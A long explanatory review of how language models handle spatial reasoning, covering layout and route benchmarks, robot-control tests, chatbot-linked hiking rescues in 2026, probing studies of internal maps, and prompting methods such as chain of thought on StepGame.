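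Rodionov and colleagues also tested superficial changes to the files. Rewriting some rooms in XML, another text format, changed accuracy by no more than three percentage points across the three question types and three models they tried. Swapping the names of objects while leaving the geometry alone had little effect on questions about angles and lines of sight, but it lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on questions about sliding an object from 60.5% to 40%. When asked to move the "sofa", which now had the outline of a chair, models sometimes looked for whatever most resembled a sofa, using what they knew about furniture when the question required only the coordinates.

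The overall scores are an imperfect measure of spatial ability because Rodionov and colleagues limited how much each model could write. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the limit on half of the questions, so its score of 39% is weak evidence about its geometric ability. GPT-5 had the lowest limit and scored 65%. All the models are from 2025, and GPT-5.4 and its successors may do considerably better.

### Three dimensions, robots and pictures

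Newer models do well on much of the three-dimensional geometry that app developers need. On Snap's benchmark, GPT-5.5 missed five of the 12 vector questions and answered the other 68 questions correctly. Those 68 cover placing objects, changing viewpoint, nesting objects and meeting constraints.

The vector questions depend on conventions that are easy to reverse. In right-handed coordinates, the cross product of the forward and up directions points right. Multiplying them in the opposite order gives left, and left-handed coordinates reverse both results. Most models used the wrong order. Twelve of 16 models failed a question about the direction in which an object bounces off a surface. The formula is r = d − 2(d·n)n, where d is the incoming direction and n is a vector of length one pointing out of the surface. If a ball travels in the direction (1, −1) and hits a floor with n = (0, 1), it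 leaves in the direction (1, 1). Snap reports that models often didn't scale n to length one. If n were left as (0, 2), the formula would give (1, 7), which is almost straight up.

Snap also asked models to repair layouts in scenes from real projects so that every movable item was visible, nothing overlapped and only the necessary items changed. Five of the six models in an earlier run failed. Most of their answers were close, with one item at the wrong depth or one item moved unnecessarily. Long scene descriptions made such mistakes more likely, because models missed the relevant relationships.

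Controlling a robot tests whether a model can turn a correct answer into a movement. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, gave models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts, then faced ten new scenes with different rooms and layouts, keeping only the notes and code it had written. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

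Those successes varied by task. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, and GPT-6.2 Astra played every melody on a toy piano, did every sum on an abacus and fitted every part on a conveyor. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Gripping a plate and lowering it between the prongs of a rack requires fine control of the hands, so the dishwasher failures don't show that the models misunderstood where the rack was. In Anthropic's own robot tests, models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move the robot.

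When the layout is in a picture, the model must first work out what is where, so a wrong answer may come from misreading the picture. *SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,400 questions about cluttered real-world images, which show 21 objects on average, more than half of them partly hidden. With four options to choose from, the best model answered 55% of the questions correctly and people answered 88%. Without options, the best model scored 41% and people 65%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and some companies' models have since improved a lot on simpler pictures. Rodríguez Salgado (2026) tested models on 110 pictures of mazes, of which GPT-5.5 solved 92% and Claude Opus 4.7 about 30%.

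### Why success on one task doesn't carry over to another

Some of the contrast comes from comparing older and newer models. GPT-4o had trouble with a turning heading, but Gemini 3 Pro did not. GPT-5 missed a quarter of the questions about the moving board, while GPT-5.4 missed about one in a hundred. But a single model can do very well on one task and badly on another, as Claude Sonnet 4 did with kitchens and living rooms.

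One reason is that route instructions break a problem into steps, while layout questions often don't. Each move leads to only one correct position and heading, and a model that writes them down needs only a small calculation to get the next ones. The latest models are good at keeping such records. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model worked out the rules of unfamiliar turn-based games, invented its own shorthand to track the state of play, and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

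Finding the largest empty rectangle in a room, by contrast, requires the model to choose a method, apply it to every obstacle and check that it hasn't missed a better rectangle. In their 2026 conference presentation of FloorplanQA, Rodionov and colleagues conclude that this kind of algorithmic reasoning is the bottleneck and that reasoning models "barely help". Their results support the first claim better than the second. In living rooms, GPT-5-mini found the largest rectangle 60% of the time and the correct free floor area 79% of the time, compared with 7% and 14% for GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model. The two models were close only on paths around obstacles, at 54% and 51%. Longer reasoning therefore seems to help a lot with areas and much less with routes through clutter.

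Notation also affects how hard a spatial problem is for a model, even when the arrangement is the same. In *SpatialBench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86% of small mazes in one text format and 34% in another. A long route with clearly defined turns can also be easier than a one-line question that depends on a convention about left and right, as some of Snap's vector questions do.

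## Why do models make mistakes about real places?

A question like "Which bakery is closest to this park?" gives a chatbot almost none of the facts it needs to answer, whereas the route and layout tests included all the necessary facts.

To answer correctly, the model has to work out which park the person means, since many cities have a Victoria Park. It needs the park's coordinates, and preferably those of the gates, because a large park can be a kilometre across. It also needs a complete, current list of nearby bakeries and the walking distance to each along the streets. It then has to compare the distances. Suppose four bakeries have operated near the park in recent years.

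| Bakery | Situation | Straight-line distance | Walk along the streets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill Lane | Closed last year | 150 m | 200 m |
| Station Road | Open, on the far side of a railway line | 300 m | 1,100 m |
| New Street | Opened last month | 350 m | 400 m |
| Market Square | Open for decades | 450 m | 500 m |

The right answer is New Street. A model relying on two-year-old text would name Mill Lane. If its text mentioned the closure but not the new shop, it would name Market Square. A model that had a perfect list but measured distances in straight lines would name Station Road. A visitor would find all of these answers equally convincing.

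### Answering from memory or from web pages

A model without a map can use only what its training text contained, and people write very little about most bakeries. Some never appear in the text. Others have closed since they were reviewed, and the old reviews don't show that.

A model can also invent places, because a name like "The Village Bakery" is likely even if the village has no bakery. It can invent a street and a walking time in the same way.

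Rough coordinates cause errors that are harder to notice. A hundredth of a degree of latitude is about 1.1 km, so a model that recalls a latitude to two decimal places can be off by up to 550 m. All four bakeries in the table are less than 550 m from the park, so even with perfect arithmetic the model couldn't reliably rank them by distance.

Text also mentions places together for reasons other than distance. A city guide may mention a famous bakery and a famous park in the same paragraph although they are 3 km apart. A model trained to predict text learns that the two names go together, and it may then name that bakery when asked for the one closest to the park.

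Models can easily overlook extra conditions in a question. If the user wants a bakery that is open on Sunday and has a step-free entrance, the model needs two more facts about every shop on the list. If it ignores both conditions, its answer will still look plausible.

A chatbot that can search the web has access to newer text, which helps with closures and openings. But if a user asks for the bakery nearest a park, the pages it finds are often lists of the best bakeries in the area, which aren't meant to include every shop or give distances from that park.

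Questions about the nearest place are especially sensitive to gaps in the list. Suppose a city has 100 open bakeries, and a model's list contains 85 of them plus ten that have closed. If the gaps and closures are spread evenly, each of the 110 open and closed bakeries is equally likely to be the closest to a given park. Even if the model measures every distance perfectly, it is right only when the closest bakery is one of the 85, which happens 77% of the time (85/110).

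### Knowledge errors and calculation errors

Naming Mill Lane is a knowledge error, because the model had wrong information. Naming Station Road is a calculation error, because the model had the right facts but used the wrong method. The two errors need different remedies. Better arithmetic, or a program that does the arithmetic, wouldn't correct a model's mistaken belief that a closed shop is open, and an up-to-date list of shops wouldn't help a model that measures straight across a railway line.

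A developer can tell missing knowledge from errors in reading or calculation by putting the correct facts in the prompt and asking again. If the answer becomes right, the model lacked the facts; otherwise, it misread them or miscalculated.

One part of *MapEval* (2025), a benchmark of 700 multiple-choice questions about places in 180 cities and 54 countries, works much like this second step. In its 300 questions, the model is given text from a map service, such as addresses, opening hours and travel times, and answers without tools. The table shows results for three of the strongest models of the time.

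| Type of question | Number | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about one place | 64 | 73% | 66% | 64% | 92% |
| Places nearby | 83 | 73% | 75% | 75% | 90% |
| Routes | 66 | 76% | 70% | 70% | 82% |
| Planning a trip | 67 | 49% | 48% | 49% | 88% |
| Not answerable from the text | 20 | 40% | 85% | 40% | 65% |
| All | 300 | 66% | 66% | 63% | 87% |

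Even when given the relevant facts, the models got about a quarter of the questions about nearby places wrong, so missing knowledge can't explain those errors. Among the questions answerable from the text, they did worst on those about trips, which required combining opening hours, visit lengths and travel times. People also got 13% of the questions wrong, which suggests that some were hard or ambiguous.

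The unanswerable questions test whether a model identifies missing information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did so on eight of 20 questions and otherwise chose an answer that the text didn't support. A person asking about a bakery would want to know that the list might be incomplete. The gap between these two models and Gemini 1.5 Pro is a rough estimate because there were only 20 questions.

All three models date from 2024, and newer ones probably make fewer calculation errors. Given correct coordinates for four bakeries, a current model should have little trouble ranking them by straight-line distance, since gpt-oss-120b almost always got distances right in simply furnished rooms. Walking distance is harder because the model has to plan the shortest path through a street network, which requires data on the whole network. Missing and outdated facts are therefore likely to be the larger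 problem for everyday questions about real places, and a more capable model doesn't necessarily have more recent data on shops.

The gaps should be worse in places that people write about less. Central London has guidebooks, reviews and news reports going back decades, while many towns in Chad or rural Bolivia have almost nothing online. *MapEval* averages about four questions per city, too few to measure the difference. A larger test would have to take its answer key from maps, which are also less complete in those places, so a model could be marked wrong for naming a real shop that the map lacks.

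### Mountain rescues in 2026

In 2026 several hikers needed rescue after using chatbots to plan their trips. In most of these cases the chatbot's advice was wrong about difficulty or supplies, or the chatbot's role is disputed, though news coverage often blamed the AI for sending people the wrong way.

In early July, two Lithuanian tourists in the Polish Tatras wanted a shortcut to the Valley of the Five Polish Ponds. According to the mountain rescue service TOPR, cited in WP Tech's *Tatry* (2026), an AI system suggested the Świnicka Ławka, a ledge roughly two-thirds of the way up the north face of Świnica, which is about 350 m high. Experienced climbers with equipment can cross it in relative safety. The tourists got stuck in climbing terrain below a crag called Niebieska Turnia and were rescued by helicopter. *ChatGPT's hiking advice left two hikers stranded on a mountain in Poland* (Mehrotra,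 2026) identifies the system as ChatGPT and reports that neither hiker had the skills for the traverse. The chatbot's main error was suggesting a real route that was too difficult for the people asking. A route-finding program would make the same mistake if its map included the ledge without a climbing grade.

The rescue on Mount Shasta in California at the end of August involved a different kind of error. Three novice hikers told the Siskiyou County Sheriff's Office that they had relied heavily on Google's Gemini for the route and for what to pack. The office said Gemini had advised "far less food and water than their group required", according to a statement quoted in ABC News' *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026). The hikers set out at 3 a.m. on a planned eight-hour ascent but reached the summit at about 7 p.m., seven hours after the recommended turnaround time.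 On the way down in the dark, they strayed into Mud Creek Canyon, where they spent the night until climbing rangers reached them.

The documented error was about supplies, and the hikers made the situation much worse by deciding to continue past noon. The sheriff's office did not say that Gemini had given them a wrong route. They were on the Clear Creek Route, which needs fitness but no technical climbing, and they left it after dark. *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry* (Peterson, 2026) quotes Nick Meyers, who manages the Forest Service's climbing and avalanche centre on Shasta, as saying that the hikers had at least tried to prepare, but "kind of turned their brains off".

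Meyers also described the clearest spatial error of the year, which did not lead to a rescue. His team met a man at a trailhead whose AI-generated map put major landmarks on the wrong side of a nearby mountain. Another visitor camped beside a "No Camping" sign because AI had wrongly told her she could, which was a knowledge error rather than a spatial one.

The most widely reported case is also the least certain. In early October, a helicopter crew lifted a 16-year-old from a ledge on Crown Mountain in British Columbia, near a climbing route called the Widowmaker Arete. Haro (2026), in *Teenager Rescued After Using Claude AI to Plot Route*, reported that Anthropic's Claude had mapped his route from the neighbouring Grouse Mountain through Crown Pass, the Crater Slabs and Crown Couloir. Haro also reported that Claude had then sent him off course, which would be a spatial error.

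The hiker disputed this within days. *Teen Hiker Rescued in British Columbia Says AI Isn't to Blame* (Haro, 2026) reports that he spent three days planning the route with Google Maps and the hiking app AllTrails, and used Claude mostly to decide what to pack. He said he had turned onto an unmarked route by accident. InternetUA's *16-річний хлопець довірився ШІ та застряг на краю прірви* (2026), which relays an interview in *The New York Times*, says that he planned the route with Claude, but there too he calls the wrong turn his own mistake. He is the best witness to what he did, but he has a reason to play down the chatbot's part, and nobody has published the conversation. The rescue manager, Paul Markey, told him that Claude knew nothing about the area. That is probably too strong if Claude supplied the place names in the first report, but correct names don't show a hiker where to turn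 at an unmarked junction.

Two other cases are thinly documented. According to the OECD's *Man Lost in Mountain After Following Faulty AI Navigation Advice in China* (2026), a 57-year-old man near Ningbo got lost in August after following wrong directions. That is a spatial error, but the summary is AI-generated and blames an "AI navigation system", which may not be a chatbot. In British Columbia, the training officer of Lions Bay Search and Rescue told The Narwhal about a group who wanted to write a song about climbing a mountain and asked AI for suggestions. It recommended Mount Unnecessary, a challenging hike for novices, and the group needed rescuing. The date of that rescue is unclear. As far as anyone has reported, the AI had the mountain's location right, but the hike was too hard for the group.

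Such a plan can be wrong even when it gets every location right, as a reporter's test in November shows. For WP Turystyka's *Wklepali trasę w telefon i ruszyli w góry* (2026), Agnieszka Kaszuba asked Gemini for a day hike in the Slovak Tatras. Gemini planned a hike of 14 to 15 km in five to six hours, starting at 8 a.m., with named stops and a packing list. It also allowed for seasonal trail closures and a break in the cable car service. Kaszuba, who knows the area in every season, thought the times suited summer. With snow and ice on the trails, she would have allowed almost eight hours of walking, not counting rests. The sun set before 4 p.m., so a hiker who followed the plan could have finished well after dark.

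The distance in that plan may have been accurate. The plan implied a speed of about 2.6 km an hour, while Kaszuba's estimate implies 1.8. The missing facts were the state of the trails that week and how much ice slows people down. The Slovak mountain rescue service had published a warning about the conditions. A bakery's opening hours pose the same kind of problem, but a wrong answer there only leads to a wasted walk.

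### How often does this happen?

The rescues can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many hikers use chatbots and come home safely. But chatbot use is growing. The superintendent of Grand Teton National Park in Wyoming told Peterson that the share of visitors who report using AI for travel information had risen from zero to 26% in about a year.

Rescues have not clearly increased. Meyers's office averages a dozen a year, and he expected 2026 to be normal. Search and rescue teams in Wyoming had received 312 calls by late October 2026, a rate that would give about 385 for the year, compared with 466 in 2025 and 377 in 2024. The totals vary so much from year to year that a small effect from chatbots would be easy to miss. Hikers also got into trouble by following Google Maps and social media posts long before they had chatbots.

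## What inside a language model makes spatial answers unreliable?

One sample question from An and colleagues states, in scrambled order, that B is left of A, C is behind B, D is behind C and E is right of D, then asks where E is relative to A. Going from A to E takes one step left, two steps back and one step right, so E is directly behind A. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got about half of such questions wrong. Four common explanations for errors like these make different predictions.

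| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Word associations stand in for geometry | Rewording or translating a question changes the answer, and positions leave little trace inside the network |
| The network represents positions but doesn't use them | Researchers can find the right position inside the network even when the answer is wrong |
| The model loses track over many steps | Errors grow with the number of steps, and the position inside the network drifts |
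| The arithmetic fails | Errors grow with the number and size of the sums, and questions without numbers are easy |

More than one of these explanations can be true, even for a single model. The small Gemma model that usually repeated a direction from the question was probably relying on word associations. Testing the other explanations requires looking inside the network.

### Reading a location out of a network

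An LLM is usually a transformer, a stack of layers that process the text one after another. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe estimates some fact, such as a city's latitude, from one of these lists by multiplying each number by a fixed weight and adding up the results. Researchers choose the weights that work best on one set of examples, then test the probe on examples they held back.

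The usual score is R-squared (R²), which compares the probe with always guessing the average:

R² = 1 − (the probe's squared errors, added up) / (the squared errors from guessing the average, added up)

Suppose three towns lie at latitudes 40, 50 and 60, and a probe estimates 42, 50 and 58. Its squared errors add up to 8. Guessing the average latitude, 50, every time would give 200, so R² is 1 − 8/200, or 0.96. A perfect probe scores 1, and a useless one scores about 0, though its score can be slightly negative on new examples.

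In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fed place names into Meta's Llama 2 models and trained probes to estimate each place's latitude and longitude. The table shows the R² scores for the smallest and largest models, which have 7 billion and 70 billion weights.

| Places | Number of names | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole world | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
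| United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

Training to predict text had therefore given the models a rough idea of where places are. A score of 0.91 allows larger errors than it may suggest. If the latitudes in a dataset had a standard deviation of 20 degrees, that score would leave a typical error of about 6 degrees, or 660 km. That is accurate enough to tell Spain from Sweden but not to rank bakeries around a park. The much lower scores for New York are consistent with this, and Gurnee and Tegmark attribute them to how obscure most of the city's schools, churches and housing projects are.

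A probe can also score well by learning geography that the network lacks. If the activations record only which country a place is in, the probe could learn the latitude of each country's centre from its training examples. To check, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training and then tested the probe on places in that country. For each place, they measured the percentage of other places' estimates that were closer to its true location than its own estimate was. Random guessing gives 50%. For the largest model, the figure rose from 7% to 16%, which is worse but still far from random. When they left out a New York borough, it rose from 26% to 43%, close to random.

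The left-out countries tended to appear in the right direction but not at the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the network arranges places in space and that the probe only learns to convert that arrangement into degrees. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) later used a method that searches for curved surfaces in the activations, and also found a representation of American locations in Llama 2 7B.

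Asking for a place's coordinates before naming it barely changed the probes' scores, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered them. A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but the network might never use it to answer a question.

### Position without heading

An and colleagues looked inside the network for positions that it has to work out from the prompt instead of recalling. They trained probes on 2,000 questions for each of their three tasks and tested them on 200 more. The table gives the English results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers.

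| Task | Correct answers | Best probe score (R²) | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where one object is relative to another | 49% | 0.37 | 19 |
| Which way someone faces after several turns | 28% | about 0 | none |
| Where a point ends up after several operations | 62% | 0.40 | 20 |

Scores of 0.37 and 0.40 are modest, since they leave squared errors about 60% as large as those from guessing the average, but they show that the middle layers hold part of the layout. Nothing similar turned up for heading. A typical heading question has someone face north, turn right, turn left, turn around and turn right again, and end up facing west. Guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time, so 28% accuracy on 200 questions could easily be luck. The wrong answers leaned towards common directions such as north and east, as the word-association explanation predicts.

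The linear probe's score of zero for heading, together with accuracy near chance, suggests that this model did not keep track of heading at all. The score doesn't prove that heading is absent, because a linear probe can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form. A failure to track heading would explain why small models do so badly on questions about left and right, whose answers depend on it.

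To test whether the model uses the information in its middle layers, An and colleagues ran it on a question, then again with one operation reversed (such as "move left" changed to "move right"), and copied activations from the second run into the first. The model's output shifted towards the answer to the reversed question. The effect was strongest in layers 14 to 18 and almost absent in the last layers. This shows that the answer depends on the middle layers, though copying a whole layer transfers the word "right" as well as the new position.

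A narrower test used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features, few of which are active at once. Removing the most important spatial features cut accuracy by 14.5% on the task with a moving point, while removing non-spatial features had almost no effect. An and colleagues also report a 29% drop on the heading task. Accuracy there started at only 28%, so this must be a relative drop, to about 20%. Accuracy therefore went from just above chance to just below it, which is little evidence that the model relies on these features for that task.

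They conclude that the network works out spatial information but fails to carry it through to the answer. Their main evidence is that probe scores peak in the middle layers and then fall sharply. The fall is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model had to reply with a single letter from A to D. Even a network that had solved the problem perfectly would need only that letter by the last layers, so a probe for coordinates would find little there.

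Llama-3-8B-Instruct's probe scores (0.38 for relations and 0.39 for the moving point) were about as high as Qwen's, but it got only 2% to 4% of the English questions right. A model that ignored its spatial information would still score about 25% by guessing, which suggests that Llama mostly failed to give its answers in the form the test required. Its low score is therefore not clear evidence of unused knowledge. The figures for the base version of Qwen, which was not trained to follow instructions, also look unreliable, because the paper lists its best layer as 31 and the network has only 28.

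An and colleagues did not let these small models reason in writing, but they suggest that written reasoning would help because the models would write down the intermediate positions.

### Losing the way in Manhattan

Evidence on losing track comes from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), in which transformers were trained from scratch only on taxi trips through Manhattan. The street map in the data has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and each trip was a sequence giving the origin, the destination and the turns between them. The transformers were never given a map, but the turns they predicted were legal nearly 100% of the time.

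That result is weaker than it sounds. Vafa and colleagues show why with a game like Connect 4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without keeping any record of the board. Similarly, a turn chosen for the wrong corner is often still legal for a taxi.

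A harder test compares two routes to the same corner. If one taxi goes north and then east around a block, and another goes east and then north, they end up in the same place with the same onward routes available. A network with a coherent map should treat them alike, but the taxi networks did badly on this kind of test. When Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by the networks' outputs, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The networks' route planning also broke down when the researchers forced the taxi to take detours.

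They concluded that the networks had not learned the map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the most accurate of these networks and found an accurate map inside it. From the activations at layer 18 of 48, they could identify nearly every intersection with at least 90% accuracy. When they changed the taxi's position on this map to a corner next to the destination, the network made the turn that would finish the trip from there. This worked in at least one trial for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. The network also represented the direction to the destination. When they disabled this representation, the taxi still made legal turns but could rarely reach distant places.

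The taxi made illegal turns because the network's signals for different intersections overlap. They overlap because the network has to represent more than 4,500 intersections with 1,600 activations, and most of the variation among the intersections lies in only 244 dimensions. Normally the signal for the true position is strong enough to stand out. When it weakens and noise builds up, the signal for a different intersection can become the strongest, and the network outputs a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's real position.

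This happens mostly in situations that are rare in training, when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test that Vafa and colleagues used to draw their map. In that test, removing the noise from the position signal cut the probability of an illegal turn by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure. Forced detours cause the same problem. In the detour test, the taxi had a 75% chance at each move of being forced to take the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability, and 25.6% of trips included an illegal turn. No single forced turn was especially harmful, but together they led the taxi into long trips along unfamiliar routes.

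Beckmann and colleagues also found that the network has similar internal signals for intersections with the same legal turns. When it briefly confuses two intersections, the mistake is therefore usually harmless, because the network makes a turn that is legal at both and then recovers its position from the previous few turns. Average accuracy stays high, but the remaining errors are hard to predict because the same confusion leads to a wrong turn only at some intersections.

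There are other reasons to doubt the original conclusion. Vafa and colleagues made only one pass through the training data, and *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that one pass is usually too few for performance to level off. That paper also changed the test trips so that a failure to plan a long route would not be mistaken for a faulty map. The taxis still made illegal turns, whether the fault was in the map or in tracking the taxi's position. The difference matters for fixing the problem, because more maps would not help a network that already has one.

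The taxi network reads only turns, not English, so it shows how a transformer can lose track of its position, but not that chatbots do so in the same way. LLMs also do worse on long routes, though, and some of their errors look similar. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reports that earlier information disrupts an LLM's recall of newer updates much more than it does a person's. A model that keeps treating "left" as west after the robot has turned may be making this kind of error, since the old heading is still in the prompt and nothing marks it as out of date.

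### Turning a description into a map

Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, tested 13 models on written descriptions of 100 simulated houses. Their benchmark, MentalMap, covers eight languages. It starts with single facts, then tests whether models can change viewpoint, account for objects someone has moved, and list which objects are in which containers.

Scores dropped most on questions about viewpoint. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 89% of single-fact questions correctly, 57% of those on updates, and only 26% of those on viewpoint. Pan and colleagues write that every model scored less than half as well on viewpoint as on single facts in any language where it handled single facts reasonably well. Their tables mostly support this, with a few exceptions such as Llama 3.1 8B in Korean, which scored 29% on viewpoint and 41% on single facts.

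A model that turned the description into a map before answering should lose accuracy in translation only through misreading, because the layout is the same in every language. Average scores were 25 points lower in Arabic than in English and 20 points lower in Thai. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 61% of the update questions right in English and 4% in each of Arabic and German. Some of this loss must come from misreading, because DeepSeek's score on updates rose from 57% to 66% when structured text replaced English sentences. Its score on viewpoint questions, which involve changing perspective, did not rise.

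One of the viewpoint tasks, a yes-or-no check on a rotation, mostly measured a model's tendency to say "yes" or "no" in a given language. Qwen2.5-7B got 90% right in English, 3% in Chinese and 0% in Japanese. The smallest model, SmolLM2, got 100% in Arabic and Thai and close to 0% in the other six languages. Scores like these would result if the correct answer were always the same and the model always said "yes" in some languages and "no" in others. Leaving the task out lowered viewpoint scores by only three points on average, so it does not explain the drop.

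Pan and colleagues wrote the spatial relations in three frames of reference: the viewer's ("to my left"), compass directions ("to the north") and an object's ("in front of the toaster"). Their main results don't separate the three, so they don't show which is hardest. The researchers also sorted the languages by the frame that speakers usually prefer, but the difference in scores was too small to show that this preference matters. Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which they class as object-centred, averaged 17% on viewpoint, while English, Spanish and German, which they class as viewer-centred, averaged 15%. Overall performance varied with writing system instead, which suggests that it depended on how much text in each script the models had trained on.

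All 13 models were better at listing the objects in a house than at identifying what contained them. Llama 3.1 8B scored 87 on objects and 53 on containment, while GPT-4o scored 97 and 88. The scores combine the share of listed items that are correct with the share of correct items that are listed. A model can copy object names from the description, but containment requires tracking which object is in which container. Even a perfect list isn't a map in the usual sense, since it records that a cup is in a cupboard but not which direction the cupboard is in.

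Written reasoning had mixed effects. It raised DeepSeek's viewpoint score from 10% to 43% in one comparison but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 16 points. Writing down each step should help if the main problem is losing track, and it did help DeepSeek. But a model that writes down wrong steps may do worse than one that guesses. Pan and colleagues did not test models trained to reason at length, which they left for later work.

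Pan and colleagues also gave some of the questions to at least three native speakers of each language, who could not take notes. All scored zero on viewpoint. They infer that people and models both struggle to hold a scene in memory from text alone. But they chose harder questions for this test and counted skipped ones as wrong. Some were yes-or-no questions, which people would sometimes get right by guessing, so a zero probably means that many participants gave up. The human scores therefore don't show that models fail for the same reason as people.

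### How much is arithmetic to blame?

Arithmetic explains some of the errors but not the worst ones. In the task with a moving point, An and colleagues found that a substantial share of the wrong answers were purely arithmetic mistakes. Without those mistakes, the results looked more like those on relations. The operations included scaling and rotating as well as moving, so the numbers could change a lot from one step to the next.

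Working out a heading, by contrast, requires almost no arithmetic. A model can number the directions from 0 to 3, then add 1 for each right turn and subtract 1 for each left turn, wrapping around between 3 and 0. Qwen2.5-7B was near chance on heading questions but much better at tracking coordinates, which requires more arithmetic. MentalMap's viewpoint questions don't depend on long sums either.

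Some errors that look like poor arithmetic may come from flawed questions. In one sample from An and colleagues, the point (2, 3, 0) is reflected across the z-axis and then moved up by 1. The reflection reverses the x and y coordinates, so the result is (−2, −3, 1), which is not among the four options. The intended answer seems to be (2, 3, 1), which results from reversing only the z coordinate before moving the point up.

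### Do language models have an internal map?

The broader dispute is whether LLMs have world models, meaning internal representations whose structure matches the part of the world they describe. One view is that a model learns only a huge collection of patterns in text. The other is that a model learns to represent where places are, because that is the most efficient way to predict text about them.

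The evidence for internal maps comes from both decoding and editing. Probes find rough coordinates for cities in Llama 2, and editing the position represented inside the taxi network changes its next turn accordingly. Beckmann and colleagues separately require that the representation match the structure of the streets and that the network use it. Their network met both requirements, which a collection of word patterns would not explain.

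The argument against language models having an internal map is that their spatial representations overlap little across tasks. In Qwen2.5-7B, An and colleagues found that only 12% to 18% of the spatial features were shared between tasks, and that the features that most affected the answers differed between English, Chinese and Arabic. A person who knows a town can use the same knowledge to point to the church, estimate how far away it is and describe a route to it. If a model uses separate representations for each question, it can get one right and another wrong about the same place.

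The two sides disagree partly because Vafa and colleagues judged the taxi network by its outputs, while Beckmann and colleagues judged it by its activations. A network with a good map can still produce bad directions. There is strong evidence that LLMs contain a rough world map, moderate evidence that small models partly represent layouts described in a prompt, and weak evidence that they represent a heading. None of these studies examined the internals of a frontier model, whose weights are usually private. Models that track position and heading almost perfectly over 200 steps must have some reliable way of storing both, whether in their activations or in their written reasoning.

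Better experiments could test whether a model has one map or separate patterns for each type of question. A researcher could edit the model's internal position for the church and then ask for its direction, its distance and the next turn on the way there. All three answers should change together if the model has one map, but only some will change if it has separate patterns. A researcher could also describe the same street in two ways, such as "the bakery is left of the bank" and "the bank is right of the bakery", and check whether the activations that affect later answers are the same.

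Reasoning models may keep the relevant record in their written chain of thought. A researcher could test this by changing "facing south" to "facing north" in a half-finished chain and letting the model continue. If the model uses its written heading, every later step should assume it is facing north. Some steps probably would not, since models in the *Grid Spatial Understanding* tests sometimes wrote down the correct new heading and ignored it in the next step.

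## Can better prompts or extra training fix the errors?

Developers can reduce these errors without connecting the model to other software. They can rewrite the prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, or fine-tune the model, which changes its weights by training it further on a particular kind of task.

### What a prompt can change

A prompt can specify the form of the answer, such as one of eight compass directions. It can also specify a convention. A few more words in the question about the stadium's VIP section would have made clear whose left was meant. A prompt can instruct the model to write down each position before working out the next. It can also describe the same space differently, such as with a drawing made of characters or a list of connected squares.

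A prompt can't supply a fact that neither the model nor the developer knows, such as the closure of the Mill Lane bakery. A prompt also can't make a model calculate reliably. Asking the model to write out its steps divides a long calculation into short ones, but the model still has to get each one right.

### Written steps on StepGame

Some of the largest early gains from prompting came on StepGame, a benchmark from 2022. Each question gives one to ten facts about where objects are, such as "A is to the left of B", and asks where one object is relative to another. The model has to find the facts that connect the two objects and combine them in the right order.

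Errors in the benchmark caused some early low scores. In *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Li, Hogg and Cohn found mistakes in 14 of the benchmark's 214 sentence templates, and 54% of the ten-fact stories contained at least one bad sentence. They corrected the questions and then gave three OpenAI models a chain-of-thought prompt with worked examples. At each step, the model had to find a fact about the current object, restate it as a simple relation and add the matching offset to the object's coordinates. Suppose A is to the left of B, C is directly above B, and D is to the lower right of C. With A at (0, 0), B is at (1, 0), C is at (1, 1) and D is at (2, 0), so D is to the right of A.

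They also tried tree of thoughts to find the right order of facts. GPT-4 proposed two ways to extend a chain of linked objects, rated how likely each was to reach the target, and kept the three best chains, repeating these steps until a chain reached the target. A model then worked out the coordinates as before. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy.

| Prompt | 3 facts | 5 facts | 10 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
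| Question and examples only | 55% | 40% | 25% |
| Chain of thought | 75% | 85% | 65% |
| Tree of thoughts, then chain of thought | 85% | 90% | 95% |

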